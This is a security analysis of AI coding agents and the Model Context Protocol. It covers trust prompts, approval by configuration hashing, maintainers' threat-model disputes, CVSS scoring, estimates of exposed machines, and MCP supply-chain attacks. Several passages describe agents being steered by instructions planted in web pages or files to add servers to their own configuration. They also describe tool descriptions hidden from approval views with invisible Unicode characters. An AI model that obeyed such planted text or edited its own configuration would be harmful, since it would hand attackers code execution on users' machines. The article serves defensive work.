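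The contributor's command runs before the reviewer has read it, which reverses the usual order of a code review. Anthropic told Immersive Labs that folder trust is meant to work this way.

Adversa's repository needed both `.mcp.json` and a settings file that approved the server, whereas Immersive Labs says `.mcp.json` alone is enough, so reviewers should check `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder before they switch to someone else's branch.

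In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported the problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Gemini CLI lists a project's servers in its first trust prompt but loads later changes without asking. Gemini CLI's good result in Adversa's comparison therefore applies only to the first time a developer opens a project.

### Choosing safeguards

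The safeguards below go from the most restrictive for users to the least visible. An application can combine them.

| Safeguard | Cases it would have stopped | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of complete commands | Letta, LangFlow, Flowise | No servers beyond the list |
| Full display before approval | VS Code's hidden settings | More technical text to read |
| Approval tied to the exact content | Cursor's changed command, Claude Code's branch switch | A new prompt after each change |
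| Configuration that the agent cannot edit | Windsurf, Codex in the Downloads folder | Adding servers by hand |

A fixed list suits a hosted service or a company's internal tool, where an administrator can choose the servers. Users pick a name, as with a local test console, and the application supplies the whole entry. A coding agent for the general public can't work this way, because its users want to add servers its developers have never heard of.

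A company can still set a list for its own staff. Adversa AI recommends a `managed-settings.json` file for Claude Code, which overrides every settings file in a repository. These lines turn off the servers that a project defines:

```json
{
  "enableAllProjectMcpServers": false,
  "enabledMcpjsonServers": []
}
```

The empty list allows none of them. Adversa says a company can list trusted server names instead, but a malicious repository can give its own server a trusted name, as the Cursor flaw shows. An empty list is safer, and developers can add the servers they need to their personal configuration.

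The approval dialog should show every field in the entry. VS Code's dialog showed only a chosen set of fields and hid the rest. A client that loops over the whole entry will also show fields that a later version adds. The client should also print unusual characters as codes, because some are invisible on screen. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, used invisible characters to hide text in tool descriptions from the approval view while the model still received it.

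Even a dialog that displays the full command can't show what a package does. As Immersive Labs points out, an entry that uses `npx` to run a malicious package looks much like an ordinary one. The dialog can at least show where the entry came from and select "No" by default.

To tie an approval to the content, a client can store a hash of the entry and compare it before each start:

```python
import hashlib, json

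def fingerprint(entry):
    text = json.dumps(entry, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def may_start(project, name, entry, approvals):
    return approvals.get((project, name)) == fingerprint(entry)
```

`entry` is the whole parsed configuration entry, including environment variables and the working folder. The function hashes the parsed data with its keys sorted, so changes to spacing or key order in the file don't cause a new prompt. If `may_start` returns false, the client should show what changed and ask again. The client has to keep `approvals` outside the project, or a repository could include its own approval. It also has to start the server from the same `entry` it checked, because the file may change before a second read.

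OpenAI objected in its reply to Mindgard that more prompts make people careless. Mindgard answers that server configurations rarely change once a project is set up, so most developers would see no extra prompts in a normal week. It offers no usage data, but the extra prompts seem tolerable, since Cursor and VS Code both prompt again after a change. Mindgard adds that Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw trust.

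The code can change even if the hash of the configuration entry still matches. If the entry runs a script in the repository, someone can edit the script without touching the entry, so Mindgard recommends also hashing the files that the configuration refers to. If the entry names a package without a version number, `npx` may fetch a newer release than the one the developer tried. Adding the version number keeps the package at that release, but the developer then has to update the entry by hand, and the package's dependencies may still change.

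The server configuration has to be protected from the agent by something outside the model, because a model that follows an attacker's text will also ignore its own rules. Blocking only the agent's file-editing tool isn't enough if the agent can also run shell commands, so the operating system has to block the write, for example through a sandbox. Vaughan wrote in July 2026 that Codex's sandbox does this for its server configuration, but in Forever's tests three months later, Codex changed that configuration in most attempts. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, since Forever advises users to keep the sandbox and approval prompts on.

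Developers can check their own setup by asking the agent to add a harmless server called `test`, with `date` as its command, to its own configuration, first by editing the file and then through a shell command. Each attempt should either fail or bring up a prompt that shows the complete entry. If `test` appears in the configuration without such a prompt, an attacker could add a server the same way by putting instructions in a web page or downloaded file that the agent reads.

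## Deciding whether a hostile server is inside the threat model

When a researcher reports that a server can run commands on a developer's machine, the software's maintainer has to decide whether the software failed or did what the developer asked. The answer depends on the threat model, the maintainer's statement of which attackers and attacks the software should withstand. If the attacker falls outside the threat model, the maintainer may close the report without a fix or a warning to users.

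### Three reports that maintainers turned down

OX Security complained that the official SDKs start whatever program a stdio entry names. Anthropic called this expected behaviour and declined to change it, and according to OX, it did not object to publication. LangChain gave the same answer, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but left developers to secure them. OX replied that "Developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix a gap in SDKs they trust.

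Only some products require the permission Anthropic describes. Windsurf's agent changed the file without asking, and hosted services such as Letta and LangFlow had no file change to approve. For those products, Anthropic's defence depends on its other argument, that the application's developers must control where the command comes from.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives a more general reason. Over stdio, the client and the server may run with the same privileges, and "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy excludes reports in which one side can only crash or stall the other over stdio. A report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the same SDK code over a remote transport, or if the flaw lets a program escape a sandbox.

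Immersive Labs reported that Claude Code starts a server from a contributor's branch if the developer trusted the folder earlier. According to Immersive Labs, Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed" and that trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the developer later checks out, including other branches. Anthropic compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code, which also doesn't ask again after a checkout, and placed a malicious branch "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

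The Immersive Labs researcher agrees that Claude Code works this way but thinks the threat model is wrong. The researcher argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone opens against it. Opening an agent is also different from opening a file in an editor, because the agent can execute what it finds.

Anthropic had given Adversa AI a similar answer about repositories that approve their own servers. It treated CVE-2025-59536 as a vulnerability because servers started before the developer had answered the trust prompt, but it considers anything that starts after the developer accepts to be covered by that acceptance. Adversa doesn't dispute this boundary, but objects that the prompt mentions only that Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here", whereas a server can reach files anywhere in the developer's account.

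Pillar Security privately reported the sign-in flaw in OpenCode to Anomaly on 29 August 2026. According to Poireault, Anomaly confirmed receipt about a month later but said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. OpenCode's *Security* states that "External MCP servers you configure are outside our trust boundary". The same policy excludes malicious configuration files, on the grounds that users control their own configuration.

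Anomaly fixed the flaw anyway on 28 September. The Hacker News reports that the company described the change as a refactor of its browser-launch code and didn't request a CVE even after Pillar asked it to reconsider. Anomaly had published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode that year, so it did not consider all such flaws outside its threat model.

### The arguments and their best replies

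**The user chose the server.** Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code encourages people to write their own servers or use ones from providers they trust. Someone who connects to a stranger's server anyway takes a risk that no client can remove.

However, an attacker may take over the server or its domain after the developer has chosen to trust its operator. Someone who adds a remote server hasn't agreed to run any of its code, so the maintainers can't be defended by a comparison with npm, which nobody calls flawed for installing a package that has changed hands. A developer who installs a package has agreed to run its code.

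The maintainers' strongest argument is that **a local server runs code anyway**. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, points out that the notebook software Jupyter has started programs named in a JSON file since about 2015. Git runs scripts from its hooks folder, and editors run tasks from project files. He argues that all of these would be vulnerable by OX's definition.

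Hirschberg, a co-founder of a security company, illustrates the difference with a Git flaw, CVE-2024-32002. Git runs hooks by design, but this flaw let a crafted repository write into the hooks folder during a clone, so outside input reached a place that only the user should control.

The MCP maintainers have been just as direct about stdio. Their meeting notes of 31 March 2026 equate it with "arbitrary local binary execution", as quoted in Cantina's *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*.

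The argument applies only if the developer chose the program, so it doesn't cover an application that lets a web visitor, a repository or a model's output set the command. Hirschberg accepts that OX found real bugs in such applications. He also accepts that these conventions rely on a person reading the file before a tool acts on it, and that this fails with coding agents, which can write the file themselves.

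Hirschberg ranks MCP in the middle of a list of tools ordered by the strength of their approval step, because Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart. Adversa's tests the following month suggest that this ranking is generous for command-line agents, where a single approval of the folder can start every server in the repository. He ranks direnv highest. It loads settings from a file when a developer enters a folder and asks for approval again whenever the file changes. Immersive Labs wants Claude Code to work in much the same way.

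One argument is that a developer who adds a remote server's web address has agreed only to send requests and receive replies, so a reply that runs a command on their machine goes far beyond that agreement.

The best reply is that a hostile remote server could already cause damage, because its responses go to a model that can edit files and run commands. OpenCode's policy describes the agent's permission prompts as a way to keep users aware of what the agent does, not as a security barrier, and recommends a container or virtual machine for isolation.

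But hostile text has to mislead the model first, and a person often has to approve the resulting command. In the OpenCode sign-in flaw, the server could reach the shell without going through the model or a permission prompt. A developer may accept a risk that depends on several things going wrong but not one that gives the server direct control.

**Thousands of developers can't each be expected to add the missing check.** OX's own list gives this argument some support. Of the ten products with CVE entries that OX listed when it published its research, it marked three as patched, one as having added a warning, and six only as "Reported". If many projects are slow to act after a researcher contacts them, even more will miss the problem on their own.

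However, only the application knows where a command came from, and if a client lets users add any server, its programmers would routinely set the "unsafe" parameter that OX proposes. The parameter would then be a weaker safeguard, though it would still warn programmers once. According to Cantina, the Python SDK describes the command field as "The executable to run to start the server", which is accurate but doesn't warn programmers against putting outsiders' input in it.

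Anthropic could add that warning without conceding that the SDK has a vulnerability. It already has a general caution in its security policy, but a programmer is more likely to see a warning in the SDK's description of the field.

### Comparing the consent with what the attacker gained

These arguments become easier to weigh with one test: did the attacker gain a power that the user's consent had not already given? A maintainer can apply it in four steps:

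1. Identify the user whose machine or data is at risk. For a hosted service, this is the operator and its customers, not the visitor who sends the command.
2. Write down what that user did and what the screen told them at the time.
3. Write down what the attacker could do afterwards, and leave out anything they could already do.
4. Compare the two. If the attacker's new power isn't covered by what the user agreed to, the report describes a vulnerability.

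In step 2, the maintainer should rely on the screen and not on a policy page, because a threat model that users have never read can't inform their choices. Santilli makes this argument in *The repository that runs code*. He reported that OpenCode 1.1.25 started servers defined in a repository's configuration file without asking, and the maintainers replied that their threat model didn't cover this. Santilli respects that decision, but also argues that most people think of a JSON file as data.

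His published test supplied the entry through an environment variable, so it shows that OpenCode ran a configured command without a prompt, but his claim about repositories depends on his reading of the code.

The table applies the test to the main cases in the disputes, along with a few related ones.

| Case | What the user agreed to | What the attacker gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote server's sign-in address runs a command (mcp-remote, OpenCode) | Exchange data and sign in through a browser | Commands under the user's account | Vulnerability in the client |
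| A local server the developer installed turns out to be malicious | Run that program | Nothing new | Not a flaw in the client |
| A visitor sets the command on a hosted service (Letta, LangFlow) | The operator agreed to host a tool, not to give visitors a command line | Commands on the operator's machine | Vulnerability in the service |
| An agent adds a server without asking (Windsurf) | Let the agent read a web page and work on a task | A program of the attacker's choice | Vulnerability in the client |
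| An install dialog hides some settings (VS Code) | The settings on display | Code loaded through a hidden setting | Vulnerability in the client |
| A trusted project's configuration changes (Claude Code) | Trust the folder | A new program | Depends on what "trust" covers |
| A programmer passes outside input to the SDK | Call a function that starts a program | Depends on the application | Doesn't settle what the SDK owes the programmer |

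#### Where the test settles the matter

The result is clearest for the sign-in address. The developer agreed to open a web page, which can't reasonably be read as agreeing to run a command. Whether the developer chose the server carelessly or an attacker hijacked it later, the developer never agreed to run its code.

Maintainers have mostly acted as if they agree. Glen Maddern fixed mcp-remote promptly, as JFrog acknowledges. After reports from Veria Labs, Anthropic twice replaced the code that Claude Code uses to open the browser, even though the attacker was a server that the user had added. Anthropic therefore treated a hostile remote server as a real threat in 2025. Its refusals in the other two disputes concern local programs and trusted folders.

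Anomaly's policy is hard to reconcile with its own wording. In security work, a program must treat anything from outside its trust boundary as possibly hostile, so if configured servers are outside that boundary, OpenCode should check the addresses they send. Anomaly seems to mean that it isn't responsible for what those servers do. That is sensible when a server deletes the data it manages, but the sign-in flaw was in how OpenCode handled text on the developer's machine.

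A maintainer can avoid the ambiguity by stating separately in the policy that the project isn't responsible for the quality or honesty of a server's tools, and that it is responsible if a server's reply makes the client do something the user didn't authorise.

#### Where it doesn't

Both sides can argue in good faith about what a user has consented to when a trusted project's configuration changes. Anthropic's case is reasonable because, according to its documentation, engineers check Claude Code's list of allowed servers into source control, so it is normal for configuration to arrive with a branch. The comparison with VS Code is also fair, but attackers have used malicious `tasks.json` files, which suggests that the convention isn't safe there either.

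Immersive Labs can point to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, which listed "new MCP servers require trust verification" among its safeguards. A developer who had read that would expect to be asked before a new server from a contributor's branch started. The trust prompt doesn't mention servers or later branches, so its text doesn't settle the disagreement.

The test can also favour a vague prompt. In Cursor, the developer approved a particular server, so a changed command was clearly outside the approval, and Cursor fixed the flaw. In Claude Code, the developer approves a whole folder, so Anthropic can say that the same kind of change is inside the approval, even though the broader approval makes the developer no safer.

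A maintainer should therefore also ask whether a typical user would expect the result after reading the prompt. By that standard, Adversa and Immersive Labs have the better argument. A user who reads "execute files here" might expect the agent to run the project's tests when asked, but probably wouldn't expect it to run a stranger's program before the first request. Anthropic's strongest answer is that developers are professionals who know that projects can run code. But Claude Code's earlier prompt warned about servers in `.mcp.json`, so Anthropic once thought the warning was worth giving.

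Anthropic has also restricted what a repository can set, blocking project settings that sent the agent's traffic to another server (CVE-2026-21852) and others that skipped the trust prompt (CVE-2026-33068). When Adversa asked why it treated the settings that approve servers differently, Anthropic said that those settings operate on a different surface and that the extra protection elsewhere was defence in depth.

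Immersive Labs proposes tying trust in a folder to hashes of its configuration files, much as a client can do for a single server's entry. It concedes that some people would click through the new prompt and that an attacker with local access could alter the stored hashes. Still, the maintainer in its scenario would have learned before anything ran that `.mcp.json` had changed.

The SDK call differs because it has two kinds of user. The programmer who writes `StdioServerParameters` has agreed to start a program, so by that measure the SDK does only what the programmer asked. The person who later uses the application may not have agreed to anything, but the SDK has no contact with them. By this test, the missing check belongs in the application. The test doesn't determine how clearly a library should warn the programmers who call it, which is what OX and Anthropic disagree about.

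### Scoring a flaw that the maintainer accepts

A CVSS score rates how severe a vulnerability is. Whoever assigns the score has already assumed that the vulnerability exists, so the score can't settle whether a hostile server belongs in the threat model. Because researchers sometimes cite a high score to argue that a maintainer should act, it helps to know how much of the score depends on judgement.

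FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, divides the system into three groups of metrics. The base group is meant to stay constant over time and across users' environments, and the other two adjust it. Published scores are usually base scores. JFrog published its choices for mcp-remote as a vector, a short code that lists each one. It begins with `AV:N`, which means that the attack comes over a network. The table spells out all the parts:

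| Part | Meaning | JFrog's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| AC | Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| PR | Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| UI | User interaction | Required | 0.62 (0.85 for "none") |
| S | Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |
| C, I, A | Harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | 0.56 each |

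The formulas below come from NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The calculation first works out how easy the attack is and how much harm it does, then combines the two:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62           = 2.835
Combined harm  = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³                            = 0.9148
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029)
                 − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵                 = 6.048
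Score          = 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835)                     = 9.594
```

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains in its own worked example, so the result is 9.6.

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.9148, or 5.873, and the factor of 1.08 no longer applies. The score is then 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8. If the attack also needs no user interaction, exploitability rises to 3.887 and the score to 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8.

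| User interaction | Scope | Before rounding | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Changed | 9.594 | 9.6 | Critical |
| Required | Unchanged | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| None | Unchanged | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
| None | Changed | Above 10, so capped | 10.0 | Critical |

The same attack with the same damage can therefore be "high" or "critical", depending on one judgement about scope.

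#### Did the scope change?

Scope records whether the flaw harms resources beyond those governed by the vulnerable program's access control. That control could be an application, an operating system or a sandbox, according to the definition quoted in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*.

JFrog chose "changed" as the scope for mcp-remote, but "unchanged" seems the better choice and gives a score of 8.8. One can defend "changed" by saying that a flaw in a small proxy exposed every other program's files. But the proxy ran under the developer's account, so the operating system already let it read those files. The attacker's commands ran under the same account and crossed no boundary that the operating system enforces. If the proxy had run in a container and the commands had escaped it, "changed" would be right.

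The scorers of the two MCP Inspector flaws made opposite choices on this question.

#### Did the user have to act?

Pillar proposed a CVSS score of 9.8 for the OpenCode flaw. The Hacker News and Poireault report the score without a vector. If Pillar used CVSS 3.1, it must have rated user interaction as "none", because a flaw that requires user interaction can score at most 9.6.

That choice is difficult to justify, because the developer has to start the sign-in. The definition of "required" covers any attack that needs a user to act first, and gives the example of an administrator installing an application. Installing software is ordinary, careful behaviour, so Pillar couldn't argue that a sign-in is too routine to count.

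The comparison with mcp-remote also weakens Pillar's position. JFrog scored that flaw as requiring interaction, although the proxy didn't wait for the developer to start a sign-in. Exploiting the OpenCode flaw required more action from the developer, so it shouldn't receive a higher score on this metric. With interaction required, the OpenCode flaw scores 8.8 if the scope is unchanged and 9.6 if it changes.

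#### One flaw, several operating systems

JFrog proved full command execution on Windows but not on macOS or Linux, and a single score hides that difference. FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 allows separate base scores for different platforms, so an advisory can give Windows its own score and the other systems a lower one if the evidence supports it.

Maintainers who publish a score should include the vector so readers can see which judgements produced the number and recalculate it if they disagree.

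## Estimating how many machines are exposed

A CVSS base score doesn't reflect how many people use a program, so anyone deciding how urgently to act also needs to know how many machines have the flaw. Reports about MCP give large figures, such as 437,000 downloads or 200,000 instances, but none of these is a count of developers' machines.

### Why a small connecting tool matters

The number of people who run mcp-remote understates the harm a flaw in it could do, because some of them publish software that other people install. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a worm designed to spread through such developers. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolation. The malware ran during installation and searched the machine for npm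 and GitHub tokens. It then tried to list the packages the victim could publish and release infected versions of them. This worm arrived in a package, but commands that a hostile server runs through a sign-in address have the same access to the developer's files.

To test how much a malicious local server could reach, the security company Kaspersky built one with three productivity tools and connected it to Cursor on a lab machine, according to its research site, Securelist. The tools returned plausible results while the server searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A network sensor triggered an alert after the server had already sent out the test project's API key and database password.

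Counting one tool's users also misses other products that share its code. mcp-remote, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Cherry Studio all passed sign-in addresses to the `open` package, so a figure for mcp-remote covers only one of the four. OX Security lists 14 products that let an outsider set a server's command, but most are web applications, so adding up their users wouldn't count developers' machines either.

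### What the published figures count

Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. Veria Labs reported more than 36,000 weekly downloads of Cloudflare's use-mcp. The largest figures come from OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, which also reports more than 7,000 public servers. OX's technical report adds the LangFlow installations that OX found through Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable on the internet.

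| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote | Copies of the package that npm sent out | How many machines run it, and on which system |
| 36,000 downloads a week of use-mcp | Copies sent to programmers and their build systems | How many people use the web clients they built |
| 150 million SDK downloads | Copies of the official MCP libraries | Whether an outsider can set a command in the finished program |
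| 7,000 public servers | Servers that OX found at public addresses | How many accept commands from strangers |
| Up to 200,000 instances | An extrapolation from the 7,000 | How many exist |
| 915 LangFlow installations | Copies listed on Shodan | Who runs them, and whether some are decoys |

The LangFlow figure is the firmest because anyone can repeat the search, but it counts hosted copies, not developers' machines.

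The use-mcp figure could be far too low or far too high. A programmer might download the library once to build a web client that thousands of people use, and those people would be exposed to the script attack. Another programmer's automated tests might download it fifty times a day for a client that nobody uses.

OX Security says its figure of 150 million downloads covers the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs, but doesn't say over what period. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month for the main SDKs. Neither number is a good measure of exposure to the flaw OX reported, because both include downloads for clients that start only the servers their users configured.

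### How 7,000 servers became 200,000

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX's researchers found 7,000 servers on public addresses with the stdio transport active and extrapolated to 200,000 "from that ratio". VentureBeat doesn't say what the ratio was, and OX's announcement gives no method. The estimate assumes about 29 installations in total for each one OX found. That may be reasonable, because most programs run behind a router or a company firewall, but a scan of public addresses can't confirm it.

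It is also unclear what OX counted as a server with stdio active. A stdio server has no network address, so a scan can't find it. OX presumably found web applications that can start stdio servers, as LangFlow can.

Some later reports stated the estimate with more certainty than the original. OX's announcement says "up to 200,000" servers, but OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* changes this maximum to a minimum, "200K+". The same page gives the number of downloads as both 50 million and 150 million. VentureBeat calls the 200,000 an estimate near the start of its article but says at the end that OX "documented" that many servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* kept the words "up to".

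An independent scan supports the smaller number. Censys, a company that maps the public internet, connected to services and asked each one which tools it offered, without running any of them. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Censys had started collecting data on 24 April, so much of that growth may come from finding services that already existed. These counts need care because one address hosted 177 services, and Censys thinks a server that offered API keys on 18 hosts was probably a decoy or a test.

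Neither scan measures how many developers were exposed to the sign-in flaws. mcp-remote makes outgoing connections and doesn't respond to unsolicited incoming ones, so scanners can't detect it. Censys found one server, apparently on a personal laptop, that offered access to a command line, but most of the large groups it found were at cloud providers. Its count is more useful as a rough guide to how many servers an attacker could try to take over and then use to attack the people who connect to them. About 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`, which would make a takeover easy if they worked as described and required no sign-in.

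### What a download is

npm adds one to a package's count each time its registry sends out the package file. It doesn't know whether a person asked for the file, or whether the same machine asked for it the day before. Several kinds of traffic push the count above the number of users:

- Automated builds often start on a clean machine and download every package again.
- Mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, download each new release.
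- Security companies download new releases to scan them.
- A developer may install the same tool on two computers, or install it again after an update.

Other effects lower the count. `npx` caches what it downloads, so restarting a client usually adds nothing. A company's internal mirror may download a release once and supply it to hundreds of employees. Repeat downloads probably outweigh these effects for most public packages, but the balance varies by package and can't be determined from npm's total.

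A company whose service has user accounts can estimate exposure more accurately. On 29 October 2026, attackers published a poisoned version of the Claude Code extension for code editors. The attack did not involve an MCP flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), Cursor offered that version for about 11 hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected and planned to contact them directly. npm couldn't do the same for mcp-remote, because anyone can download a public package without an account.

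### A worked estimate for mcp-remote

An estimate for the day JFrog disclosed the flaw, 9 July 2025, needs four more values besides the download count:

```
exposed machines = downloads
                   × distinct machines per download
                   × share with an affected version
                   × share on Windows

attacked machines = exposed machines
                    × share that connect to a hostile server
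```

Only the number of downloads has been published. Every percentage in the table below is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation behaves.

| Value | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (published) | 437,000 | 437,000 | 437,000 |
| Distinct machines per download (assumed) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Affected version (assumed) | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Windows (assumed) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
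| **Exposed machines** | **2,200** | **28,000** | **125,000** |
| Connect to a hostile server within a year (assumed) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Attacked machines** | **0.2** | **28** | **1,245** |

The share with an affected version is high because the fix had been out for only 22 days, and `npx` may keep using an older copy. The estimate counts only Windows machines because JFrog demonstrated running full commands only on Windows. Counting all operating systems gives about 70,000 machines in the middle case, but the attack was more limited on Macs and Linux computers.

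The range for exposed machines is wide, from about 2,200 to 125,000, but even the highest value is less than a third of the download count. The range for attacked machines is much wider, from probably none to more than a thousand. Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Assumption changed | Attacked machines at its low value | Attacked machines at its high value |
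|---|---|---|
| Distinct machines per download | 7 | 70 |
| Affected version | 17 | 33 |
| Windows | 14 | 42 |
| Connect to a hostile server | 3 | 280 |

Better download data would therefore do little to improve the last line of the estimate, which depends most on how often developers connect to a hostile server. Nobody has published a measurement of that rate. OX's test of public directories showed that an attacker can easily get a server listed, but it did not measure how many people would then connect.

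The middle result of 28 is also an average over very different outcomes, because attacks through a hostile server would come in clusters. If an attacker took over a server that 5% of the exposed machines used, about 1,400 machines would be at risk at once. In a year without such a takeover, the number might be close to zero.

The calculation treats the percentages as independent, but they aren't quite. For example, people who connect to unfamiliar servers may also be slow to update. Automated builds mostly run on Linux, so any real data on operating systems should cover people's computers, not all downloads.

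A company doesn't need any of these assumptions for its own staff. It can search developers' home directories for client configuration files such as `mcp.json`, as VentureBeat recommends, and note which ones start mcp-remote and on which system. The search will also show the remote servers' addresses, which the company needs to begin judging the last value.

### What attackers have done

A machine is exposed if an attempted attack on it would work. Most recorded attacks involving MCP servers use a simpler method than exploiting the sign-in flaws. The attacker publishes a server as a package, or alters an existing one, and developers run it themselves.

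The best-known case is postmark-mcp, from September 2025. Postmark, an email delivery service, says somebody used its name for an npm package it had no part in. The package worked normally for 15 versions, then version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that found it, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The server didn't need to run commands on the developer's machine, because the developer had already given it the job of sending email. Its author then deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

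Koi also estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that "maybe 20%" of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It called this a guess, and the figure looks high for two reasons. Koi counted each active download as a separate organisation, and *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, puts the package's total downloads at about 1,643. That total includes earlier, harmless versions, although an entry without a fixed version number could have moved to the malicious release later.

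In September 2026, attackers altered dforge-mcp, a genuine MCP server package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the findings of CloudSEK, a security company. The attackers could already change the project's source code, and npm accepted releases from its automated build, so they could publish as well. The bad release carried a valid certificate of origin. It opened a remote command line for the attackers when a client started the server, so people who had only installed it were safe. CloudSEK suspects that the attackers got in through a developer's infected machine. A sign-in flaw would provide the same kind of access. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

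A package's weekly downloads can greatly exaggerate the damage from a malicious release. The malicious Tensorlake release was the latest version for about 36 minutes. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute. Researchers detected the release after about 11 minutes, so at an even rate npm would have sent out about 13 copies by then, and more before it removed the release. Some of those 13 would have gone to scanners.

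In 2026, a worm called SANDWORM_MODE used MCP differently, by installing its own server on the machines it infected. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* says that the attackers published 19 packages with names resembling those of real ones, hoping that developers would mistype a name. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* says that the worm put its MCP server in a hidden folder and added it to the configuration of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. The worm also changed Git's settings so that every repository the developer later created or cloned would contain its scripts.

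According to SC Media, the part of the worm that installed the server also collected API keys for at least nine AI providers. Researchers at Socket thought the attackers were probably still testing it. The worm was running code on the machine before it changed any MCP configuration, so the hostile server gave it a way to stay there and reach the developer's AI tools. Stricter approval of new servers could therefore limit what such a worm gains but wouldn't keep it off the machine.

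ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the security company Aikido found an old worm in four new npm releases in September 2026. One of them, feishu-docx-mcp, was an MCP server, judging by its name. The worm's file was identical to one researchers had documented in May, but npm's automatic scan let it through.

### Whether anyone has used the sign-in flaws

No public account of an attack through a sign-in address describes a victim, a hostile server or a captured reply. For mcp-remote, the CISA assessment in the MITRE record lists no exploitation, but it dates from the day of disclosure. A social-media account called aviatrixtrc claimed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw and then using passwords from configuration files to reach other systems. The claim may be right, but the post gives no details that would let anyone check it, so it isn't enough to call the flaw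 exploited.

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which many security teams use to decide what to fix first. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, a newsletter article about OX's research, reported that none of OX's CVEs were in the catalogue and that no exploitation had been confirmed. Those CVEs concern programs that start servers, and LangFlow's flaw didn't have a CVE, so the article doesn't cover mcp-remote.

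A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE number, and Anomaly never requested one for the OpenCode sign-in flaw, so attackers could use that flaw widely without it appearing there. A security team can quickly search the catalogue for CVE-2025-6514, but a missing entry isn't a good reason to delay an update.

Attacks through remote servers are also harder to discover than malicious packages. Researchers can download a public npm package and compare it with the previous version, which is how Koi and CloudSEK could describe single altered lines. A hostile remote server can send the harmful address to one chosen visitor and a normal one to everyone else, including researchers, and leave no public record. More package attacks are on record, perhaps partly because they are easier to detect.

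The developer's own machine may still hold evidence of an attack, because mcp-remote printed the sign-in address before opening it and some clients save the output of their local servers in log files. Anyone who used an affected version on Windows can search those files for the line that asks the user to visit a page. An address that doesn't start with `http`, or one that contains `$(`, deserves investigation. A clean log doesn't rule out an attack, because a program that ran under the developer's account could have edited it.

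## Releasing a fix and getting it installed

A fix protects developers only once they are running the fixed version. The maintainer has to release it, and users have to find out that they need it. The sign-in flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode were nearly identical, but OpenCode's users were far less likely to hear about the fix.

### Two fixes for nearly the same flaw

| Event | mcp-remote, 2025 | OpenCode, 2026 |
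|---|---|---|
| Finder reports the flaw | JFrog gives no date | 29 August |
| Maintainer releases the fix | 17 June (0.1.16) | 28 September (1.18.33) |
| CVE number | Reserved 23 June | None |
| Finder publishes the details | 9 July | 19 October |
| Days from fix to publication | 22 | 21 |
| Record that scanners can use | 9 July | None |

In both cases, users had about three weeks to update before the details became public.

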